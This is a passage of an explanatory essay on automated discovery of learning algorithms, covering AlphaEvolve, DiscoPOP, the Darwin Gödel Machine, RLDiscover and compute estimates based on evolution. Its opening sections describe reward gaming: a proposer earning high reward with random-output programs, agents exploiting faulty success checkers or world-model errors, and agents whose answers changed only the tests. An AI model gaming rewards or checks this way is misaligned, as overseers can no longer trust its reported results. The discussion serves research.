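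A proposer should be rewarded for problems of the right difficulty. One simple rule sets the reward to zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise to the solver's failure rate. If the solver succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts, the reward is 0.75. If it succeeds in 12, the reward is 0.25. Under this rule, the proposer could get about 0.9 indefinitely with a program that prints a random number from one to ten, because the solver would guess the output correctly only about 10% of the time, and neither the proposer nor the solver would learn anything. Rejecting programs with unpredictable outputs prevents this.

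Running the code can't catch every bad problem. If a solver must infer a program from a single example that turns 2 into 4, both doubling and squaring fit, so a solver that picks the wrong one has made no mistake. A valid program can also be pointless. But when the problem is to predict a program's output, running the program gives the correct answer, barring a computer error.

Other checkers are much less reliable. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, and they agreed with OMNI-EPIC's success check 72.7% of the time. At that rate, people would dispute about 6 of the 22 results in the run described above. If the check wrongly reports success, the system builds harder tasks on a skill the agent doesn't have. If it wrongly reports failure, the system may avoid a useful kind of task.

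Such errors do most damage on hard tasks. Suppose a checker recognises every success but also passes 10% of failures. If an agent succeeds half the time, about 9% of the attempts that earn a reward are really failures. If it succeeds 5% of the time, about 66% are, so most of the reward reinforces the wrong behaviour. With a generator that keeps tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, this problem will arise constantly. Extra compute doesn't fix it, because an agent that practises more has more chances to find the checker's fault.

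### Can a model replace human curiosity?

OMNI assumes that a model trained on human writing has absorbed people's sense of what is interesting. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar assumption by recreating Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures from 2008 until about 2016. A small neural network drew each picture by calculating a colour for every point. Visitors chose pictures they liked, and the site produced slightly changed copies. After many rounds, visitors published a result for others to continue from. Nobody set a goal, yet visitors found recognisable faces, animals and cars.

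Earle and colleagues replaced the visitors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images. In each session, it started from a published picture or from random ones, chose among 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations, then published one. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions. The table compares its collections with those produced by human visitors and by purely random choice. The first measure is how closely a collection's best matches resemble 1,824 everyday objects. The other two are how much the pictures differ from each other and how much their one-sentence captions differ. Higher is better on all three.

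| Who chose the pictures | Resemblance to objects | Variety of pictures | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini, with 25% of choices made at random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

Gemini found recognisable objects almost as well as people did, but its collections were hardly more varied than random ones. It often published dozens of near-copies of the same picture. It also took smaller steps from one picture to the next. One line of human pictures went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. Gemini reached a car too, but most of the pictures on the way were already car parts: a seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

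More memory didn't reliably help. When the model could see its last ten steps instead of one, variety fell, and several runs filled with soda cans seen from above. Random choices made the pictures more varied but less refined. Giving the model 1,000 personalities, written by another language model, raised the variety of captions slightly above the human level. However, 10% to 20% of the pictures in collections with many personalities were noisy patterns that people would struggle to describe. The captioning model still gave them varied descriptions, which inflated the measured variety.

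In Picbreeder, unlike in environment generation, no agent has to learn from the pictures. OMNI-EPIC gets information from its agents' successes and failures, and it checks new tasks against similar old ones, which should reduce repetition. But its longest run covered only 200 tasks, and agents were assumed to be able to solve them all. Repetition might become a problem in longer runs, and a stronger model may not solve it, since Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in a comparison by Earle and colleagues. They think larger and longer experiments, with people as judges, are needed to settle how far such models can go.

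### New discoveries from familiar ideas

The tasks in these systems mostly rearrange human ideas. Moving platforms, levers and balls to kick into a goal are common in video games, and a bridge with both gaps and moving segments combines two familiar obstacles. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no copies of their environments, but they can't rule out that the language model had seen similar ones. They suggest that a growing archive could eventually lead the model well beyond its training data, but this hasn't been tested.

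An agent can still learn something new from a familiar task if the feedback comes from somewhere other than human data. A physics simulator can calculate how a robot falls even if nobody has seen a robot fall that way. A computer can run a new program and return the correct output. AlphaGo found strategies that surprised expert players because the rules of Go determined who had won, regardless of what people thought of the moves.

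World models and model-based judges don't offer the same guarantee. If an agent tries something absent from a world model's training data, the model has to extrapolate what happens next. An agent might learn to walk up a wall because the model generated that result, and a video judge might then give the climb a high score. Extra compute is therefore most useful in subjects where an exact check exists and takes little compute, such as programming, formal mathematics and games with fixed rules. Elsewhere, these generators can produce far more tasks than before, but a search that runs for long enough will also find errors in the models that supply and score them.

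## Can language models write better learning algorithms?

Language models can write a learner's code as well as its tasks. Since 2024, researchers have used them to rewrite loss functions, reinforcement learning rules and the software through which a language model works. These searches need far fewer trials than random mutation does. But each trial of a learning algorithm still requires training a model, so testing has become the main limit on these searches.

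### A model edits and a test decides

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Most of the others follow roughly the same loop:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a simple starting program, and writes an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns a score.
2. The system takes a good program from its archive and puts it into a prompt.
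3. A language model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it. The system discards programs that crash or give wrong answers.
5. The best of the rest go into the archive, and the loop starts again from one of the programs there.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the "fitness function" that selects. If the archive kept only the top-scoring program, the search would soon only refine one idea. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve therefore uses islands, which are populations that evolve separately, or a MAP-Elites grid whose axes are properties such as program length.

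Informed edits save trials because they can make several interdependent changes at once. For example, many learning rules square their prediction errors, so a few huge errors can dominate training. The Huber loss reduces this problem by squaring small errors but counting large ones only in proportion to their size. A search that uses random mutation has to add a threshold, a comparison and a second formula to find it, and none of these is much use without the others. A language model can write the Huber loss in one edit because it appears many times in the model's training data.

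If one random edit in 1,000 helps, compared with one informed edit in 20, then 100 trials give a random search a 10% chance of finding an improvement and an informed search a 99% chance. These rates are invented, but real informed searches have also used fewer trials. Lion's search tested 20,000 to 30,000 different programs, and *AutoML-Zero* tested at least 90 billion. The searches described below mostly tested between 80 and a few hundred. The comparison isn't exact, because the searches looked for different things and some started from better code.

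Choosing the best of 100 candidates provides fewer than seven of Byrnes's bits, so this kind of search depends mostly on what the language model learned from human text. That biases the search towards ideas people have already written down.

### DiscoPOP

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched for a loss that trains language models on human preferences. The data consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which answer a person preferred. The training should raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Its progress on one pair is

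ρ = log(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − log(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)

If the model has doubled the first probability and halved the second, ρ is about 1.39. The standard hand-made method, direct preference optimisation, minimises log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where β is a constant. This loss shrinks as ρ grows.

Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code and scores of several known loss functions, and GPT-4 proposed a new one. After some automatic checks, they used the new loss to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter model, measured the result on a conversation test called MT-Bench, and gave GPT-4 the score. They repeated this for about 100 losses. In an earlier test on image classification, GPT-4 tried softened labels, then a form of squared error, then a combination of the two, which did better than either.

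The loss they named DiscoPOP mixes two formulas:

(1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ)

where w rises from 0 to 1 as ρ grows. When the model favours the wrong answer, the loss behaves like direct preference optimisation, and it moves to an exponential as the model improves. Its curve isn't a simple bowl, as the curves of hand-made preference losses typically are.

The gains were small. The table shows scores on MT-Bench, which guided the search, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which didn't. The AlpacaEval figure is how often the trained model's answer beat GPT-4's, with an error of about one percentage point.

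| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 7.888 | 11.2% |
| Highest scorer in the search | 7.978 | 10.7% |
| Second discovered loss (PADLL) | 7.941 | 14.1% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.2% |

The highest scorer in the search did no better than the hand-made loss on the second test, so small differences on MT-Bench predicted later performance poorly. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP partly for its results on the later tests, so those results are less independent than they look. With AlpacaEval's correction for answer length, DiscoPOP scores 14.8% and a publicly released model trained with direct preference optimisation scores 14.7%. GPT-4 proposed the losses and also graded the answers in both tests.

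GPT-4's weights stayed fixed, so it adapted only through in-context learning from the scores in its prompt. The smaller model's weights changed during each test, but every test started from the same model.

Testing candidate losses can take less compute if a loss found on one kind of problem works on another. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a search that optimises its loss on simulated robots and then transfers it to language models. This allows many more trials, but the approach depends on the transfer working.

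### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve edits whole programs, and its most valuable results at Google have come from problems with fast, exact tests. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes two of them. One is a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The other is a faster kernel, a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large matrices during the training of Gemini, and AlphaEvolve found a way to divide the matrices that made the kernel 23% faster on average. AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware, only the measured running times.

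Even a gain of 0.7% can justify a search that uses a lot of compute. By the break-even formula from the second section, the search saves more compute than it uses if it takes less than about 1/144 of the total compute budget, as Google's surely did.

However, neither result is a new learning algorithm. The faster kernel performs the same multiplication as before, so Gemini learns the same things in less time. The time saved depends on how much of training the kernel took up. If it took up 10% of training time, a 23% speed-up would shorten training by about 2%. AlphaEvolve doesn't change the weights of the models that write its code. It can help people train the next model faster, and they can then use that model in AlphaEvolve, but they do this through Google's ordinary development process.

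Other groups have built similar systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta uses one to write kernels for its own models. The system reportedly achieved speed-ups of 1.2 to 17 times over standard library code and cut development time from weeks to hours. These are Meta's own figures, and standard library code is easier to beat than expert code. *KernelEvolve* describes its results against expert code only as competitive. Meta's engineers also supplied a written store of hardware facts for chips that the language models had never read about. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, so the loop doesn't seem to depend on anything only Google has.

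AlphaEvolve can also handle slower tests. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), it rewrote a program that searches for better bounds on how quickly the work of multiplying matrices grows with their size. Each candidate ran for about five hours on one GPU, so a hundred tests in a row would take about three weeks. Each new program started from the best solution its parent had found, so that earlier progress wasn't lost. A separate calculation in exact fractions later confirmed the resulting bound, ruling out the possibility that rounding errors had made it look better than it was.

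Mathematicians can write an exact check of this kind, but setting up the search still takes work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They recognized many of the requirements only after seeing early results.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In DiscoPOP and AlphaEvolve, the program that runs the search stays the same. In 2007, Schmidhuber described a theoretical alternative called a Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

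The system improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. The language model's weights never change. The rest of the agent is a set of Python files, which the agent can edit because it is built to edit code. If it gets better at programming, it should also get better at improving itself.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the agent failed and suggests one general improvement. The agent makes that change to a copy of its code, and the copy tries a set of programming tasks. The copy enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than the original.

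The choice of parent favours high scores but also agents that the search has neglected. Its weight for each agent is

1/(1 + exp(−10 · (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working offspring)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and already has four working offspring gets a weight of 0.5/5 = 0.1. An agent that solves 40% and has none gets about 0.27, so the search is nearly three times as likely to pick the weaker one.

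Over 80 rounds with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model, the score on SWE-bench, a test made of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%. A separate run used OpenAI's o3-mini to solve tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set, which is the fairer measure.

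The search found sensible engineering changes. The agent learned to view and replace parts of a file, to retry when its answer was empty or changed only the tests, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. The best open-source agent that people had written around Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51% on the same SWE-bench tasks, so the search roughly matched hand design with the same language model, starting from much simpler software.

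Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made the biggest difference. Two ancestors of the SWE-bench winner scored lower than their parents, and a search that kept only the best agents would have discarded them.

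Self-improvement mattered less than the system's name suggests. When the first agent made every change, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, almost two-thirds of the full system's gain of 30. The remaining 11 points are the evidence that better agents are better at improving agents. In three repeats on Polyglot, the full system's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a ten-point difference there probably isn't luck. Repeating the SWE-bench comparison would have been expensive, because each full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks. The two reduced versions with published costs were about $10,000 each, so the full system's extra points also came with more than twice the spending.

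Testing accounts for much of that cost. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost around $350, so testing all 80 agents this way would have cost about $28,000. To save money, the system first gave each agent ten tasks, and only agents that could still edit code received the other 50. The most promising then got 140 more.

Some improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of 3.5, the first agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent 59.5%. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only about one point higher than the first agent with either Claude model (33.3% compared with 32.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Its improvements seem mostly to have compensated for weaknesses of o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues count the gain as evidence that they generalise.

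The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring, or retrain its language model. Zhang and colleagues leave both for future work and say that training a foundation model would take too much computation. The system therefore improves how an agent works without changing the learning algorithm that produced the agent's knowledge.

### Rules that avoid the textbook

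In reinforcement learning, language models can rewrite the learning algorithm itself. They write it as readable code, whereas DiscoRL encodes its rule in a neural network. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) forbade the standard mechanisms, including bootstrapped targets and the usual split between a policy and a value function, to see whether a language model could devise an unfamiliar algorithm.

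The language model either rewrote one complete part of a rule or combined two rules. When it combined them, the search was more likely to select a second parent whose code differed from the first's. Otherwise, the model would often have merged a rule with a near-copy of itself. Weighting score and code difference equally worked best, with a final score of 0.65 to 0.69 out of 1. Selecting the second parent on score alone gave about 0.50, and on difference alone about 0.56.

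The choice of language model mattered even more. GPT-5.2 produced the rules with scores of 0.65 to 0.69, while Claude 4.5 Opus reached only 0.37 to 0.47 in the same loop. Neither model's weights changed, and the small networks used to test each rule learned from scratch every time.

Every candidate needed 25 training runs, five on each of five tasks. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a search of ten generations used around 1,200 GPU-hours. Sygkounas and colleagues then tuned the constants in the two best rules and compared them with PPO, DQN, A2C and SAC (soft actor-critic, a hand-designed method for continuous control) on ten tasks, half of which were new.

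The better of the two evolved rules had the highest average on three tasks, tied on two and lost to a hand-made rule on five. It scored 248 against PPO's 95 on Swimmer, where a simulated snake-like robot has to move forward, but 1,604 against SAC's 4,595 on Walker2d, which uses a two-legged robot. These figures come from the best point in each training run, and the evolved rules often got worse before the end.

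One of the two rules learns a model of the environment, uses it to plan a few steps ahead, and trains the policy to copy the plans. It avoids the forbidden mechanisms, but planning with a learned model is an old idea. Sygkounas and colleagues describe their discoveries as new combinations of existing mechanisms, and suggest that both the search space and the language model limited what the search could find. Such results would be expected if most of the information in the search comes from published work.

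### RLDiscover and cheaper tests

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and starts from standard code for SAC, PPO and DQN. It divides each algorithm into five parts, which handle the observations, the targets, the loss for the value predictions, the loss for the policy and the reward for exploring. A language model with fixed weights edits these parts, at first one at a time. A bandit algorithm gives more attempts to the parts where edits have helped. Later, the model may change several parts together, and its prompt includes short notes on what has and hasn't worked.

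Training a reinforcement learning agent properly takes hours, and the result depends heavily on luck. On one robot task, the same discovered program scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9 in three runs that differed only in their random numbers. Reliable scores need long, repeated runs, but a broad search needs cheap ones. Li and colleagues use three stages, in the same spirit as Li and Talwalkar's early stopping for architectures:

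| Stage | Programs | Training steps | Runs per program | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 50,000 | 1 | 37 |
| 2 | about 18 | 200,000 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 million | 3 | 29 |

The whole search takes about 87 GPU-hours. Running all 230 programs through the last stage would take about 1,330.

The scheme works only if short runs predict long ones. Scores from the second stage had a rank correlation of 0.80 with final scores, where 1 would mean the same order. The first stage's correlation was 0.73, but much of that came from differences between tasks, so it is weaker evidence that the stage can rank programs for a single task. A rule that learns slowly but finishes well may never get past the first stage. Li and colleagues compared the staged search with one that used the same compute but fully trained every candidate, which limited it to 13 to 43 candidates per search.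 The staged search did better with SAC but not consistently with PPO or DQN, and the pooled difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers claim only that the staged tests are more efficient, not that they produce better rules.

RLDiscover improved the average score in all 26 combinations of algorithm and task, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. One robot's score for pushing an object rose from 5 to 1,825, but most of the increase came from a single successful run out of three.

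However, the starting code was often weak, and the search improved strong code much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the search raised SAC's score from 5,094 to 9,054. A widely used open-source version of SAC, with the same network size and settings, scored 11,002 without any search. When Li and colleagues started from strong open-source code instead, all nine scores rose, but the median gain was only 2.6%, and six of the improvements were smaller than the variation between runs.

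The discovered changes support the same conclusion. In 16 of the 17 best SAC programs, the language model had replaced the squared error with the Huber loss or a similar loss, and most also compressed very large observations. Li and colleagues note that both ideas had appeared in earlier systems, although some of the schedules and combinations were new. Because the programs are readable, people can see why some transfer badly. One program developed on a walking task changed its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, and it helped on only two of eight other tasks, while the best program in that comparison helped on seven.

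### Is automated AI research the same project?

Each of these systems automates part of a researcher's job, and several change learning algorithms, which is Clune's second pillar. But AI research also includes deciding which problem matters and what would count as progress on it. Here, people made those decisions and wrote them into the evaluator. None of the systems generated its own training environments, which is Clune's third pillar.

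The two projects would come closer together if a system could improve the foundation model inside it. The system would have to change the model's training code, train a new model and check that the new one was better at research. Testing one change at full size could take a large training run, so a search would have to rely on small models and short runs, as RLDiscover does. It would then face the same problem of scale as VeLO.

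Recursive, a company Clune co-founded, has raised $650 million to try. The Decoder reports that the investment valued the company at $4.65 billion and came from investors including Google's venture arm, Nvidia and AMD. Rocktäschel leads it with Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce. They plan to start with AI that improves AI, then move on to other sciences. When the company launched in May 2026, it had published no concrete technical results. Clune is a senior author of *Darwin Gödel Machine*, so that paper gives some idea of how such a system might work. However, the agent in that paper only rewrites the software around a model that someone else trained.

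Whether such a system would speed itself up depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next. Suppose the first round of research makes a system 10% better, and each gain leads to another half as large. The gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to about 20% before progress stops. If each gain led to another at least as large, progress would continue. AlphaEvolve's 0.7% saving gives the next search only 0.7% more compute.

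The Darwin Gödel Machine offers more direct evidence, because it compares agents that improve themselves with a fixed agent that improves others. After 80 rounds, the self-improving system scored 11 points higher on SWE-bench. About 51% of its new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the first agent made every change. This suggests that the agents became better at modifying themselves. But the rate was also 33% in a version where agents modified themselves but always built on the latest agent, so part of the improvement came from having good earlier agents to build on. The language model was also frozen, so its abilities limited how far the software around it could improve.

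## How much compute would this route to AGI need, and would that be enough?

A search for a learning algorithm uses nearly all its compute on training and testing learners, so its cost is a product:

total compute = candidates × training runs per candidate × (compute for the learner + compute for its environment, per run)

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common estimate puts the human brain at the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on that estimate a person's brain uses roughly 10²⁴ FLOP while they grow up and learn a profession. Suppose a candidate for AGI needs that much training compute before anyone can tell whether it works, and its environment takes no compute to run. Testing 10,000 candidates five times each would then take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By comparison, DiscoRL's larger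 discovery run took at most about 3 × 10²² FLOP, based on the peak speed of its chips.

Screening candidates with small runs first could greatly reduce the compute needed. Screening a million candidates at 10¹⁸ FLOP each takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and full tests of the best 100, at 10²⁴ FLOP each, add 10²⁶. Testing all million in full would take 10³⁰ FLOP, about 10,000 times as much. But screening works only if the candidates that do best in small runs also do best in full tests, and VeLO's failure on large networks gives some reason to doubt that.

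The hardest number to estimate is how many candidates such a search would need. Evolution is the only search known to have produced general intelligence, so several researchers have tried to work out how much computation it used.

### Counting evolution's computation

The best-known estimate of the compute needed is in Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a similar bar to AGI, though not quite the same. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the report treats compute as a key bottleneck and asks when enough of it will become affordable. It estimates how much is enough using six comparisons with biology, or "anchors".

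The evolution anchor adds up everything that nervous systems have computed since the first animals with neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, lay out its three factors:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals alive at any time × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. The roughly seven billion people alive today together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP a second, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but for most of evolutionary history there were far fewer people or none. By this estimate, evolution used 10⁴¹ FLOP, as much computation as raising 10¹⁷ (a hundred million billion) people at 10²⁴ FLOP each.

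Cotra gave this anchor only 10% weight, because she expected human-designed methods to be at least as efficient as natural selection. She also expected better algorithms to bring the evolution figure down to about 10³⁶ FLOP by 2100. The anchors together gave a median of roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. In an update two years later, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040.

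Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had counted neurons instead of animals. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include other animals, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons. They wrote that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. That is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP over the year.

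The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. A realistic electrical model of one neuron takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, and a more detailed one takes thousands of times more, while the most abstract models take about one. At one FLOP per second per neuron, the low end is 10³⁴ FLOP per second, a thousand times the published figure. The total for the year is then 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is close to Cotra's number. But her nematodes, with 302 neurons each, use only about 33 FLOP per second per neuron, so the two estimates agree only if a very crude model of a neuron is enough.

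Ege Erdil calculated an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun, assuming that computation is as efficient as physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt substituted the efficiency of a human brain and then of a whole human body, and got 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These results are mildly reassuring because they are close to 10⁴¹, but they aren't independent confirmation, since both methods depend on an estimate of how many FLOP a brain performs.

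### Cheaper compute and bigger budgets

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That model came out in 2025, and newer ones have probably used more, but developers rarely publish the figures. A few times more would hardly affect the size of the gap:

10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would take about 20 years to grow by a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴, which suggests that rerunning evolution might become feasible in the 2040s.

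Most of that growth, however, comes from spending. The cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of only 1.49. Multiplied together, these give the roughly fivefold growth. Only the second is cheaper compute in the sense of Clune's argument. On a fixed budget, closing the gap would take 47.5 doublings of computing power per dollar, or about 83 years at 1.49 times a year.

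Even that is a long extrapolation from a short record. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* fits its trend to three years of chip sales. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of chips. Epoch AI's range for the growth rate, 36% to 66% a year, gives a wait of 65 to 107 years. If performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, the wait would be 95 to 119 years.

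Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long. If the largest run costs $500 million today and spending grows by a factor of 3.5 each year, the cost of a single run would pass 1% of the world's annual output in a little over six years. After 20 years, it would be hundreds of thousands of times world output. If spending stopped growing at 1% and only the price of compute kept falling, the largest run could reach the evolution figure after about 64 years.

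The supply of chips also limits compute. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, so training runs that grow fivefold a year must use a rising share of that computing power. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. At peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about four days, but it would need about two trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ FLOP.

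At the H100's efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would use as much electricity as the world now generates in about 600 million years. Lower chip prices alone therefore can't make compute cheap enough, because the energy used per operation also has to fall by many orders of magnitude.

### How much less could a directed search use?

People who build a search don't have to copy evolution's waste. Shulman and Bostrom give several examples. Natural selection wasn't directed at intelligence and often worked against it, because larger brains need more food and take longer to mature. Much of evolution involved things like the continuing contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep recurring. Cotra adds that animal populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depended on food supply.

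Nobody knows how much compute this would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 would leave 10³⁶ FLOP, still two billion times the compute used to train Grok 4, and saving 25 would leave less than DiscoRL used.

Counting the bits a search must find gives a rough idea of how much compute it might need. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, or 8 × 10⁹ bits. If a search had to find that many bits, and gained one bit from each comparison of two candidates at 10²⁴ FLOP per candidate, it would need 1.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP, about six million times less than evolution. If the learning algorithm took up only a million bits, the search would need 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 4,000 times Grok 4's training compute. At present growth rates, bigger budgets and better chips could together close a gap of that size in about five years.

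The comparisons have to happen one after another, so a million of them would take about 2,700 years at one a day. Training more candidates in parallel helps only a little because, by Byrnes's argument, picking the best of a thousand gives ten bits of information. Meta-gradients get more information from each run, but so far they work only over short stretches of learning.

Starting from a foundation model reduces the compute needed much further. If a search tried 10,000 changes to an existing model, and each test took 1% of Grok 4's training compute, it would need 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. With fivefold growth per year, a single project could have that much in three years. But the resulting model would get most of its knowledge from human text, and the search would miss any change whose benefit shows up only in longer training. This approach also differs from evolving a learner from nothing, so its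 feasibility is little evidence about whether there would be enough compute for the original version of Clune's idea.

### Simulating a world as well as its animals

The evolution anchor counts the computation inside animals but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*, objects that neurons respond to stimuli, which also have to be computed. A program that plays Go needs a simulated board, and a simulated worm needs simulated soil. He thinks this could add many orders of magnitude to the estimate but doesn't commit to a figure.

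His own examples include the video game Minecraft, which takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, and a weather-forecasting supercomputer, which performs 6 × 10¹⁶. Running either for the whole 10¹⁶ seconds of animal evolution would add less than a hundred-millionth to the total.

One copy of Minecraft is too small a world for 10²¹ animals, though. In reply to Sempere, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how much compute could go to simulating a whole planet. Simulating the animals' brains takes 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so using another 4 × 10²⁴ for their surroundings would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, that provides about 10¹² FLOP per second for every 10-metre square, roughly the power of a good graphics card. Kokotajlo thought this would probably be enough. If every worm needed its own graphics card, the total would rise to about 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Sempere wasn't fully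 convinced, since animals and objects have to cross from one square to the next and the world has to stay consistent.

At the far extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate of 10⁶⁰ FLOP for simulating every molecule on Earth. They spent about 20 hours looking for a better estimate of the compute needed to simulate the environment, then gave up. The natural approach is to find the simplest world that could still produce intelligence, but the estimate would then rest on a guess about what would have been enough, rather than on what evolution did.

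Shulman and Bostrom doubt that closely imitating nature is the best way to evolve intelligence. An artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly, and it might need very little compute to run. A simple environment can contain very hard problems, as formal mathematics does. So Sempere's objection probably doesn't raise the compute estimate by much, if somebody can design such a world.

Time is a harder obstacle to overcome than either side of that exchange allowed for. To fit 600 million years of evolution into ten, a simulation would have to run 60 million times faster than life. A neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, and the simulation would have to reproduce that in 17 picoseconds. A two-gigahertz chip takes 500 picoseconds per clock cycle. Even if each simulated millisecond took only one cycle, the run would last 300 years, however many chips it used. A practical search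 would need shorter lives, fewer generations or much coarser time steps, and nobody knows whether it would still work with those changes.

### Luck that nobody would notice

The evolution anchor also assumes that repeating evolution once would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence arises on only one suitable planet in a million, a search that copied evolution would need about a million attempts, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP in total. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's suggestion that this kind of luck could raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude.

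The existence of people does not rule out such long odds, because it is subject to an observation selection effect. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether that happens on nearly every planet with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

What we can infer from intelligence having evolved on Earth depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that intelligence evolves on one planet in ten or on one in a billion. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of all observers. Every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. The first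 hypothesis implies 100 million times as many such observers, so it becomes 100 million times as likely as the second.

The second approach makes hidden luck a minor worry, but it leads to conclusions that many people find hard to accept. For example, under it, anyone who gives any credence to a world with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain that they live in such a world. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also ask what the history of life can show without this approach.

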